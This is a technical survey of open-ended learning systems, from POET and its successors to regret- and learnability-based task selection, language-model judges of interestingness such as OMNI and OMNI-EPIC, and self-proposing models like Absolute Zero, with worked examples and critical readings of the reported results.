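*One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) proposes a more practical design that combines the controller and the world model in a single network called ONE. It mostly deals with tasks that a user provides. To learn a task, the system first copies both its current network and the original, untrained network. The two copies get equal time to learn the task by trial and error, until one succeeds or the time runs out. The untrained copy is included in case earlier learning has made the current network worse at the new task.

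If a copy succeeds, the system records its inputs and actions. It then trains ONE to reproduce this behavior and the older skills still worth keeping, and to predict the observations from every attempt, including the failures. This retraining uses stored records, so the agent need not repeat its old skills in the environment. Schmidhuber expects retraining to make related skills share parts of the network, which should make further skills of that kind faster to learn. If no task on the list is solved within the time limit, the system doubles the limit and goes through the list again.

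Comparing how often the experienced copy learns a new task before the untrained one would directly measure transfer, meaning whether earlier skills help or get in the way. Schmidhuber's 2018 report describes this design but doesn't test it. To show that play helps, an experiment would also have to train ONE on self-invented tasks beforehand, rather than only on tasks provided by users.

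## POET: generating environments together with the agents that solve them

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) generates many environments, trains a separate agent in each, and regularly tests the agents in one another's environments to see whether skills learned in one help in another. If an agent from elsewhere does better than an environment's current agent, a copy of it replaces the current one. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, call solutions that help in other environments "stepping stones".

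POET builds on a method that Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley published in 2017, which evolved mazes together with neural networks that solved them. A maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it, and a network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. Brant and Stanley called this requirement a minimal criterion. It excluded any maze that was slightly too hard for every current network, even if one of them could have learned to solve it with a little training. It also didn't reward a network for improving on a maze it had already solved. POET admits environments that no agent can solve yet, as long as one makes reasonable initial progress, and it keeps training every agent.

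### A robot and its obstacle courses

In the 2019 experiments, a simulated two-legged robot walks from left to right across a two-dimensional obstacle course. A small neural network receives 24 numbers, including ten distance measurements, and controls the motors in the robot's hips and knees. At each step, the robot's external reward is

130 × distance moved − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × motor force,

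or −100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. An attempt lasts at most 2,000 steps. The robot has solved a course when it reaches the end with a total of at least 230, which requires fairly efficient walking.

POET describes each course by ranges for stump height, gap width and stair height, along with the number of stairs and the roughness of the ground. It picks the size of each obstacle at random from these ranges and stores the random seed so it can rebuild the same course later. When a mutation first introduces stumps, their heights range from 0 to 0.4. Later mutations raise or lower these limits by 0.2 at a time, up to a maximum of 5.

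POET starts with flat ground and an agent with random weights. At regular intervals, it creates new courses:

1. Every course whose agent scores at least 200 can become a parent.
2. POET makes 512 altered copies of the parents. Each copy gets a new random seed and a copy of its parent's agent.
3. It applies the minimal criterion, keeping only courses on which the copied agent scores between 50 and 300.
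4. It ranks these by novelty, the average distance between a course's numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
5. Going down the list, it looks for the best available agent for each course and checks the minimal criterion again with that agent. It admits courses that pass until it reaches a set number.
6. If there are now more than 20 active courses, it retires the oldest. Retired courses still count when POET calculates novelty.

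An agent solves a course by scoring 230, but POET's upper limit for admitting a new course is 300. POET can therefore admit a course that an agent already solves, unless the agent crosses it about as easily as flat ground, where good agents score over 300.

Between these rounds, every agent trains on its own course with evolution strategies, a form of evolutionary search. At each step, it makes n = 512 copies of the agent's weights θ, adds random noise σε_i to each copy and lets each one attempt the course. If E is the score and α the learning rate, the new weights are

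θ + (α / nσ) Σ E(θ + σε_i) ε_i.

Suppose an agent had a single weight of 1, and two copies with weights of 1.1 and 0.9 scored 60 and 40. The sum divided by nσ would be (60 − 40) / (2 × 0.1) = 100, which is positive, so the weight would increase.

POET also tests transfers at regular intervals. For each course, it tries the agents from all the other courses, both as they are and after one training step on the new course. The best of them replaces the course's current agent if it scores higher.

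### From crouching to jumping

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to move forward on flat ground without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET mutated this environment into one with small stumps and began training a copy of the agent there. The copy could move forward at first, but its crouching posture often made it stumble. Over several hundred iterations, it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

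At iteration 1,175, the jumping agent, which had learned on a harder course, beat the crouching agent on flat ground and replaced it. It kept training there and developed a faster gait that used less energy. Given 3,000 iterations, the upright agent scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching one. Wang and colleagues also trained the crouching agent for 3,000 iterations on flat ground with transfers turned off, and its gait hardly changed. It was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a very different gait would be better.

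### Terrain that simpler methods could not solve

To test whether POET was necessary, Wang and colleagues tried simpler methods on courses that POET had created and solved. They first used the same evolution strategies to train agents from scratch on courses with wide gaps, rugged ground or high stumps. The best scores in five runs of up to 16,000 training steps were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, respectively. The agents learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stand still until time ran out, which avoided the penalty for falling. Results were similar on two other courses, one with very large steps and one with both gaps and stumps.

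Wang and colleagues then built a curriculum for each of 18 target courses. Each curriculum began on flat ground, and whenever the agent scored 200, each obstacle value had an equal chance of staying the same or moving one mutation step toward the target. They graded the targets by how many of three thresholds each met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. Courses that met one threshold were "challenging", those that met two were "very challenging", and those that met all three were "extremely challenging". The curricula often reached the challenging targets but stopped well short of the others.

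This comparison favors POET. The targets were courses POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The curriculum also received only as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its line of ancestors, although POET had also trained agents on many other branches without knowing which would be useful. The experiment is good evidence that a direct path can miss necessary skills, but it does not show that POET is an efficient way to reach a particular goal.

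Wang and colleagues tested the role of transfers more directly by running POET without them. None of the three runs without transfers solved an extremely challenging course, while all three normal runs did. Each normal run made about 19,000 attempts to replace a resident agent, and 49% to 54% of them succeeded.

A run of 25,200 iterations took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Almost all of this computation was spent simulating walks. Training 20 agents for that many iterations takes up to 258 million attempts at a course, and the training steps for the transfer tests add about 185 million more. POET took an average of 2,178 iterations to solve an extremely challenging course after it first appeared, compared with 638 for a challenging one.

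### Comparing courses by how they rank agents

The original measure of novelty compares stump heights and gap widths, so it works only for obstacle courses described by such numbers. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) replaced it with a measure that needs no description of the environment. They reasoned that an environment poses a new kind of challenge if it changes which agents do well.

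The program scores every active and archived agent in each environment. It limits the scores to a fixed range, so that differences between agents that all do very badly, or that have all mastered the course, do not count. It then ranks the agents and rescales the ranks from −0.5 for the worst to 0.5 for the best. The distance between two environments is the straight-line distance between their lists of rescaled ranks.

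The scores in this example are invented, and all lie within the limits.

| Agent | Flat ground | Gentle hills | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walker | 290 → 0.5 | 250 → 0.5 | 120 → 0 |
| Croucher | 250 → 0 | 210 → 0 | 60 → −0.5 |
| Walker with one leg raised | 210 → −0.5 | 170 → −0.5 | 240 → 0.5 |

The hills lower every score but leave the order unchanged, so their distance from flat ground is 0. The distance between the stumps and flat ground is

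√[(0.5 − 0)² + (0 + 0.5)² + (−0.5 − 0.5)²] ≈ 1.22.

POET would therefore rank the stumps above the hills. An environment's novelty is still its average distance to its five nearest neighbors.

The measure depends on a varied population of agents. Three agents can be ranked in only six orders, not counting ties, and a single agent could not distinguish any environments. The new measure is more general than the hand-designed one, but on the original obstacle courses it took 82% more computation to produce the same variety and difficulty.

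Enhanced POET saves some of this computation by making transfers stricter. With 20 courses, the original POET compared each resident with 38 candidates, because it tried the 19 visitors both with and without an extra training step. If all 39 agents were equally good and only chance separated their scores, the best candidate would beat the resident 38 times out of 39. In Enhanced POET, a visitor must beat the resident's best score from its last five evaluations. It gets a training step only if it passes, and must then beat that score again. On the original courses, the stricter test reduced successful replacements from about 50% to 22%. POET reached the same level of difficulty with about 80% of the computation, so many of the original replacements were probably unnecessary.

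The new version also generates terrain differently, using a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, which takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. The first networks produce flat or sloping ground. As mutations change their weights or add units and connections, the landscapes become more irregular. This allows shapes that nobody specified in advance, which would have been hard to compare using the old measure of novelty.

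Wang and colleagues again tested simpler methods, using 15 landscapes from the early, middle and late stages of five Enhanced POET runs. They tried both evolution strategies and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents either trained directly on the target landscape or followed a curriculum that raised it from flat ground to full height in steps of 2%. These methods solved the early landscapes but failed on the late ones. The targets were again landscapes that POET had solved, but PPO's failure makes it less likely that the 2019 result came from a weakness of evolution strategies.

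### How long did it keep inventing?

A score on a fixed test cannot measure all of an open-ended program's progress. Wang and colleagues instead count the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. An environment counts if it meets two conditions:

- It passes the minimal criterion when tested against every agent that has appeared in the run so far, including archived ones.
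- An agent eventually solves it.

The count excludes environments that are impossible or that an earlier agent would find too easy. It does not measure whether a new challenge is worth solving. With an upper score limit of 300, as in 2019, it can include a course on which an existing agent already scores 250.

In the original POET, ANNECS leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000. Growth slowed only slightly after about 30,000 iterations, because agents needed longer to reach the score that lets a harder environment reproduce. Each run took about 12 days on 750 cores, with 40 active environments.

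Wang and colleagues attribute the leveling off to the original terrain, which has only a few types of obstacle, with regular shapes and limited variations, and so eventually provides no new challenges. This is plausible, but they changed the measure of novelty and the transfer rule along with the terrain, so their comparison does not isolate the cause.

The network that draws Enhanced POET's courses outputs one height for each position, so it can't create overhangs, moving obstacles or doors that need a key. The robot's body never changes, so no amount of training will get it across a gap that is physically too wide. Wang and colleagues expect ANNECS to stop rising eventually, once there are no new courses left that the robot can cross. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), a survey, covers later systems that let the body evolve together with the controller and the environment,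 and describes them as emerging ideas that don't yet form a unified method.

In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), an outside group, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, ran Enhanced POET with 20 active environments instead of 40 to save computation. With agents of the usual size, the growth of ANNECS slowed earlier, after about 13,000 iterations, and with smaller agents the program solved far fewer environments. The group suspected that fixed networks eventually become too small for the courses. Their version uses an evolutionary method that can add units and connections to the agents, and in its best variant ANNECS kept growing steadily.

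But network size can hardly be the whole explanation, because agents in the best variant generally had fewer units than agents in the other versions. The best variant also used a different training method and a different transfer rule, and it evaluated many more agents. Nasir and colleagues ran each version only twice because a single run took 50,000 to 200,000 processor hours.

### Testing the method on game levels

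*Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) studies PINSKY, a version of POET that generates levels of a simple video game. The player, chased by monsters, has to pick up a key and take it to a door. A random generator can easily produce levels that no player can finish, so PINSKY needs a different minimal criterion. It rejects a level as too easy if a player making random moves wins, and as too hard if a planning program that can simulate future moves loses.

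Dharna and colleagues removed this criterion in two runs, and most of the levels in both became very similar. In games with one door, agents solved 61% of the levels without the criterion, compared with 83% and 90% in two runs with it. In games with several doors, they solved 10%, compared with 29% with the criterion. Some of the unfiltered levels may have been impossible, which would lower these percentages regardless of the agents' skill. The loss of variety is stronger evidence that the criterion matters, although it comes from only one run for each type of game.

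They also grouped the levels by features such as the number of monsters and the length of the shortest path. Most transfers were within a group, but in the six runs with the minimal criterion, they report that between 39% and 75% of solved levels involved a transfer from another group. This fits the argument that useful skills can come from unlikely places, though it does not prove that the levels were unsolvable without such transfers.

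One agent trained on a copy of an older, still unsolved level, with a monster moved directly into the player's path. It never won on the copy, but what it learned there enabled it to win the older level.

Transfers can also do harm if the reward is poorly chosen. The game originally gave one point each for killing a monster, picking up the key and opening the door. An agent that killed two monsters could replace one that had found the key, even though it was no closer to winning. When Dharna and colleagues rewarded agents for winning quickly instead, the agents solved more levels and transfers became less frequent.

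### Specialists and generalists

A POET run can solve increasingly hard problems without producing any single agent that can solve them all. It produces a collection of agents, each adapted to its own course. When Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 environments of an Enhanced POET run on all 80, none could solve most of them. Agents generally failed on courses created much later than their own and had only limited success on earlier ones.

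Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, kept the evolving environments but trained only one agent. Their method, ACCEL, makes small changes to existing courses and selects those with high estimated regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. In ten runs on the type of terrain used in 2019, the agents solved an average of 12% of randomly drawn extremely challenging courses. Agents trained with two other single-agent methods solved 1% and 2%.

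The ACCEL agents did much worse on recreations of six of POET's hardest courses, with average success rates between 0% and 12%. However, each POET agent had trained on a single fixed course, while the ACCEL agents faced a new version at every attempt, generated from the same obstacle ranges. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not test POET's agents on regenerated courses, so the result does not show how much of their success depended on knowing one arrangement of obstacles.

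ACCEL needs only one graphics processor and far fewer simulated steps than POET. Its paper gives the number as less than 0.5% of POET's total in one place and less than 0.05% in another. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis that includes this work, repeats the first figure, which also fits the size of POET's runs better. ACCEL used 2.07 billion steps, so the second figure would require POET to have used more than 4 trillion. Even if every walk in the three 2019 POET runs had lasted the full 2,000 steps, training and transfer tests would have used only about 2.7 trillion.

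### From terrain parameters to code

More recent systems use language models to widen the range of possible environments. In *LLM-POET*, Aki, Ikeda and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn descriptions such as "environment with many holes" into terrain for simulated soft robots. The program mutates an environment either by giving the model the same description again, which produces a different result each time, or by having a language model rewrite the description.

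For each environment, they compared POET's score with that of the best of five agents trained only in that environment. POET's average advantage was 1.11 ± 0.42 with the language model and 0.83 ± 0.42 with pattern-producing networks. The advantage was about a third larger with the language model, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty.

In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes both the environments and the agents' policies as Python code, by altering code from earlier rounds. The system searches for environments in which the current policies do badly, and for policies that do well in them. It keeps the earlier environments and policies, and returns a mixture of policies with a probability for using each one, so it does not have to rely on a single specialist. In one example, the environment code eventually included its own check that a level could be solved. Without such a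 check, a generator rewarded for the agents' failures could make impossible levels, which POET's minimal criterion is meant to exclude.

*GenEnv* (2025) trains a language model to generate tasks while another learns to solve them. It keeps training the solver on stored attempts from earlier tasks, so that one agent can retain old skills while learning new ones. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey from August 2026, also describes DE-Gen, which generates parts of a level while the agent explores it, and Agent-World, which combines software tools and database contents in new ways to expose gaps in an agent's abilities.

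## Telling worthwhile tasks from trivial ones

A program that writes environments in code can keep producing tasks forever, and many of them will be new and learnable but hardly worth the training time. *OMNI* gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new configurations. The agent fails at first and improves with practice, so every new arrangement brings learning progress. POET's minimal criterion would also admit such tasks, because it tests only their difficulty.

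### Three scores for a task

Programs that select training tasks commonly score them by learning progress, regret or learnability. Suppose a task gives an external reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Learning progress is the change in p over a stretch of training. Regret is the gap between the agent's average reward and the best possible average, which is 1 − p if the best agent always succeeds. Learnability is p(1 − p).

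The success rates in this table are invented.

| Task | Earlier p | Current p | Learning progress | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult maze | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Fetching a red cup | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fetching a blue cup | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Walking on flat ground | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Calling a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
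| Maze with no exit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difficult maze has 19 times the regret of walking on flat ground, because the agent has far more left to gain there, but the two tasks have the same learnability. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) explain learnability as p, the chance that an attempt succeeds and so gives the agent something to learn from, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − p. Learnability is therefore p times the regret. The same arithmetic applies to the group-based training of language models, where two attempts at a task have a 2p(1 − p) chance of producing one success and one failure.

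A weakness of learnability is that it stays at its maximum for the coin toss, even though there is nothing to learn. True regret is zero, but calculating it requires the best possible result, which is usually unknown. Estimating regret as the best result seen so far minus the average gives the coin toss a regret of 0.5.

Even true regret can be misleading. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes "regret stagnation", in which chance or hidden information keeps regret from falling. For example, suppose a prize lies behind one of two identical doors. The best policy for each arrangement opens the correct door, but an agent that can't see through doors will choose correctly only half the time. Its regret stays at 0.5 and its learnability at 0.25, even though its learning progress is zero.

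All three scores are the same for the red cup and the blue one. They measure how much an agent can learn from a task, so they cannot show whether the task is worth learning.

### Testing regret against learnability

PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates regret by training a second agent alongside the student. The environment generator also learns, and its reward is the second agent's score minus the student's. It gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail. In theory, under certain conditions on the rewards, the student can solve every solvable level if neither it nor the generator can gain by changing its policy alone. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, generators trained this way tend to produce too little variety, and that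 methods that select from random levels usually do better.

Those methods, including ACCEL, estimate regret without a second agent. One common estimate is the best result the agent has achieved on a level minus the result it expects. Another averages how far the agent's results exceeded its expectations.

Rutherford and colleagues checked both estimates in a simulation of a robot that finds its way to a goal using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first estimate did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. The second correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already solved. Agents trained with these estimates therefore spent much of their time on levels they had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the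 agent predicts its own results badly because it sees so little of its surroundings.

Their alternative measures success directly. By default, it tests the current agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels then come from this collection, and the other half are new random levels. After 50 rounds of training, the program builds a new collection.

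To compare methods, they tested each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the small percentage where it did worst. Training on learnability gave better results on these worst levels in robot navigation and in two kinds of grid world, though in single-robot navigation all the methods had similar average success over the full set. With several robots moving at once, training on learnability did better than training on random levels, but the existing regret-based methods did not.

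The problem was mainly in how regret was estimated, so this result does not show that regret is the wrong target. Rutherford and colleagues also scored levels by 1 − p after removing all the unsolvable ones, which comes close to true regret, and this worked about as well as learnability. When they left the unsolvable levels in, the same score did badly because those levels scored highest. Learnability avoids this problem because impossible levels score zero, but measuring success rates takes many extra attempts. In *DÉJÀQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) chose learnability for mathematics problems written by a language model because it requires no estimate of the best possible result.

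Mead and colleagues tried instead to improve the estimate of regret. In their mazes, a locked door occasionally blocks the only route, so the agent has to find a key first. Random generation rarely produces such levels, and the older estimates tend to miss them because those estimates favor levels where the agent has already done well.

Their estimate uses the rewards the agent expects during an attempt. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.2 at the start, reaches a position from which it expects 0.7, and then fails. If the world is deterministic and the expectations are accurate, some policy could get at least 0.7 from the start, ignoring discounting, so the regret is at least 0.5. Mead and colleagues report that this estimate works better than the older ones. Combined with a generator that builds each level while the agent explores it, it also beat existing methods, especially in larger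 environments.

An overconfident agent may expect to succeed in a maze with no exit, which would give that maze a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore assign zero to any level the agent has never solved. This rule also excludes some difficult levels that the agent could learn, since an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

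Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune argue in *OMNI* that formulas for interestingness have repeatedly failed because agents find ways to score well without doing anything interesting. They propose using a language model's judgment instead, since language models learn from the large amount people have written about what they find interesting or boring. The program still uses learning progress to find tasks of suitable difficulty, and the language model then filters out the boring ones.

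They first tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They treated 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting three or four pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks were impossible for the agent. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a list of what the agent could already do and examples of how to choose interesting tasks, and GPT-3 labeled the rest. The program multiplied the probability weight of every task labeled boring by 0.001. If all 105 achievable tasks offered the same learning progress and GPT-3 labeled them correctly, this would reduce the boring tasks' share of training from 86% to 0.6%.

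The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. BabyAI is a grid world where agents follow written instructions, and the kitchen is a three-dimensional simulation.

| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all 105 | Crafter, interesting 15 | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and interestingness | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

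In Crafter, the filter helped the agent learn more of the boring tasks too, probably because making tools already involves gathering materials several times. A version with perfect labels did about as well as the one with GPT-3. The language model also handled boring tasks that combined two familiar ones or renamed an old one, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood".

These experiments are good evidence that a language model can recognize repetitive tasks, and that skipping them speeds up learning. They are weaker evidence about interestingness more broadly, because the researchers made the boring tasks by repeating, combining or renaming the interesting ones. In the kitchen experiment, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself, while the other two methods drew on random combinations of up to ten steps, most of which were too difficult. Difficulty, rather than interestingness, may explain much of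 the difference in those results.

### Writing the environment and its test

OMNI-EPIC, in which language models also write the environments, keeps an archive of learned and failed tasks. The archive starts with three task descriptions, and the program repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random task from the archive and retrieves similar ones, up to five that agents learned and five that they failed.
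2. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reads these examples and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.
3. The same model writes the world, the reward, the conditions for ending an attempt and a success test in Python. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it.
4. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the program discards it.
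5. An agent trains on the task for two million steps, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. The success test decides whether the agent has learned the task. If it has, the task enters the archive as learned. Otherwise, a language model revises the environment, for example by simplifying it, and the agent tries again. If the agent still fails, the task enters the archive as failed.

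The reward and the success test are separate because they have different purposes. For the task "run forward", the reward can encourage speed and natural leg movements, while the test only checks whether the robot has passed a certain point. The agent never trains on the test, so it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in the test.

In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The program then combined the two into a harder bridge, which an agent also learned to cross. When an agent failed to get through a field of ten randomly placed obstacles, the next version had nine obstacles in a regular grid, and a collision no longer ended the attempt.

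Faldor and colleagues did five runs with training. In the one they describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and GPT-4o rejected one as uninteresting. Over 25 tasks in each run, agents that started from earlier policies had a median success rate of 63.2%, compared with 36.8% for agents that started from scratch.

They then changed one part of the program at a time. When the examples in step 2 were random instead of similar, agents learned only 5 tasks. Without examples of failed tasks, they learned 7, because the program kept generating tasks like those that had already failed. Without any mention of learnability in the instructions, they learned none. But the instructions in that test also included a request for rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks harder. Each number comes from a single run.

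Longer runs of 200 iterations involved no training, and the program treated every task as solved. The tasks were more varied than in versions without the archive or without the requests for interesting tasks. But variety was measured by comparing the text and code of the tasks, so the results don't show whether an agent could have learned to solve each new task.

Faldor and colleagues measured progress in the training runs with ANNECS, a count of new environments created and solved, which they took from Enhanced POET. They added the condition that a language model must also classify the task as interesting. OMNI-EPIC's count was still rising when the runs ended, and it was higher than in the versions without an archive or a check for interestingness. However, the runs were short, and the new condition made no difference to OMNI-EPIC's count because every task had already passed a similar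 check before training.

### Generated worlds as training environments

Two members of the OMNI-EPIC team later used code-writing models to train a single agent for Craftax, a difficult game of survival, crafting and combat (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*). Their program picks a level that the agent solves at least half the time, favoring levels with high learnability. An open-weight language model, Qwen3-235B, then writes a new level based on it. The model also receives information on what the agent can and cannot do in the full game. Early levels provided extra supplies and ready-made workstations, which later levels removed.

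The agent earned a large bonus for reaching each level's goal. Without this bonus, it could ignore the goal and collect the game's easy rewards for eating and gathering, and the program would then wrongly classify the level as difficult.

The table shows average scores in the full game after two billion training steps.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Random choice of earlier levels to build on | 46.44 |
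| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Language model sets goals but cannot change the world | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training on the game | 41.59 |
| Language model gets no information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |

Agents trained with the full method also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of attempts, while agents trained with the comparison methods never defeated one. Neither generating levels without reference to the agent nor selecting random maps by learnability, the method of Rutherford and colleagues, was better than ordinary training. Random maps in Craftax differ in layout but follow the same rules and require the same sequence of skills, so even the best of them don't let an agent practice a late skill early.

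Mitsides and colleagues don't need to judge interestingness separately, because the score in the full game determines what is worth learning. This makes trivial variations less of a problem, but it also gives the process a fixed goal. They acknowledge that learnability can still favor levels that agents win by luck about half the time, and suggest adding a measure of learning progress to exclude them.

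Other projects use generated code for different kinds of environments. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent to build worlds for agents with simulated bodies, *PlayTrain* (2026) trains agents on JavaScript games written by language models, and *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) adapts environments to a navigation agent's current policy.

A neural network can also generate the world directly, by predicting what an agent will see after each action. Genie, a system from 2024, produces game environments this way. Faldor and colleagues point out that this work neither trained agents in those worlds nor adapted their difficulty. Learned worlds aren't limited to the rules of an existing game engine, but they can hallucinate, for example by making objects appear or vanish. Mitsides and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed engine, and accept that their language model therefore cannot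 invent entirely new mechanics. Learned worlds also make success harder to test, because a program usually cannot look up the exact position of an object in them. A model would have to judge success from images instead, and in 2024 Faldor and colleagues found such models too inaccurate.

### Faulty tests and human taste

Success tests written as code are also sometimes wrong. Faldor and colleagues showed videos of robots to 50 people, who agreed with the tests 72.7% of the time. At that rate, people would disagree with about 6 of the 22 verdicts in the run described above.

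The published code shows how such errors arise. In one task, the robot has to start a chain reaction in a row of dominoes, but the test passes if any single domino moves downward fast enough. In another, the robot has to pick up debris on a construction site and put it into bins. This robot cannot pick anything up, so the code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when it touches the right bin.

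Because the test is separate from the reward, the agent doesn't train on such mistakes, but they can still enter the archive. A task wrongly marked as learned becomes an example for the task generator, and the policy trained on it can become the starting point for the next agent. Faldor and colleagues expect models that judge images to become accurate enough to replace these tests.

The language model's judgment of what is interesting is also subject to Goodhart's law. *OMNI* warns that this judgment could become unreliable if someone trained a task generator to produce whatever the model rates as interesting, and proposes continually updating the model with human ratings. The experiments with OMNI and OMNI-EPIC did not test this risk, because the language models that proposed tasks were not trained to get good ratings.

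A more basic objection is that a language model's taste comes from people. OMNI-EPIC's instructions explicitly favor tasks that are useful to humans or fun to watch, which could exclude dull exercises that a robot needs. Faldor and colleagues reply that environments similar to the training data would still be useful, and that they could not find the generated ones online. They also suggest that a growing archive could lead the models well beyond human examples, but leave this for future work. The online search is weak evidence of originality, since it might not find a new combination of familiar elements either.

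Human taste may not even prevent an agent from producing trivial variations. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a simulated body on an island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored, but set no task. It could take notes, and the island was reset every hour. In one 30-hour run, the agent discovered that throwing the rock hard enough created new cubes, and that blocks flew higher when it threw them during a jump. From hour 15 to the end, it laid a different pattern on the ground every hour, including a star, an octagon and several constellations.

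Agents with 30 hours on the island generally did better than newcomers at four set goals, such as building a tall tower, so they learned something from their free activity. But of the 13 agents, the one that spent most of its time laying patterns was also the only one that never recorded how to combine jumping with moving, and it never got onto a raised platform.

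## Language models that set their own problems

A language model can act as both proposer and solver, training on problems it writes itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Absolute Zero*, without any human-written problems or answers. They trace the approach to Schmidhuber's work of 2003 and 2011, the year of PowerPlay. Their models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, so "zero" refers only to this later stage of training.

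### Three questions about one program

Each task consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. Hiding one of these parts produces three types of task:

- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that makes the program give a certain output.
- Induction: write the program from examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

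Suppose the program adds up a list of numbers, the input is [2, 3, 5] and the output is 10. In the deduction task, the solver must give the output, 10. In the abduction task, it must give an input, and any list that adds up to 10, such as [4, 6], is correct. In the induction task, the solver sees half of the examples and must write a program that also works on the others, so a program that only stores the answers it has seen will fail.

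For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on the input to get the output, so the proposer can't supply a wrong answer. For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and a description. The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing or use software packages that could do damage. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. That check alone would still let through half of all programs that return a fair coin toss.

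Training can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Valid tasks go into a store, and the proposer's prompt for each new task includes a few of them, with an instruction to write something different.

### The proposer's reward

To find out how hard a task is, the model attempts it n times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

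Zhao and colleagues say that this favors tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for a task that the solver gets right only once. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875 and four successes earn 0.5. What limits the difficulty is the risk that no attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n.

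The table compares this reward, for eight attempts, with learnability, p(1 − p).

| Chance of solving the task | Expected reward | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 26% | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The reward is highest for tasks the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts, it would peak at a success rate of about 6%, so measuring success more precisely would push the proposer toward harder tasks. Learnability peaks at a success rate of 50% regardless of the number of attempts.

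Like learnability, this reward can be high for a task where the solver can only guess. A program that reports whether some distant digit of π is odd always gives the same output, so the check for randomness doesn't reject it. A solver that can't work out the digit would guess right half the time, and the proposer would earn about 0.5 for a task that teaches at most one arbitrary fact.

### What the training achieved

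Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on three coding and six math benchmarks. The table compares the results with those of models that other groups trained on human-written tasks.

| Starting model | Training tasks | Coding | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General | self-written | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
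| General | 57,000 human-written, math | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coding | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding | self-written | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
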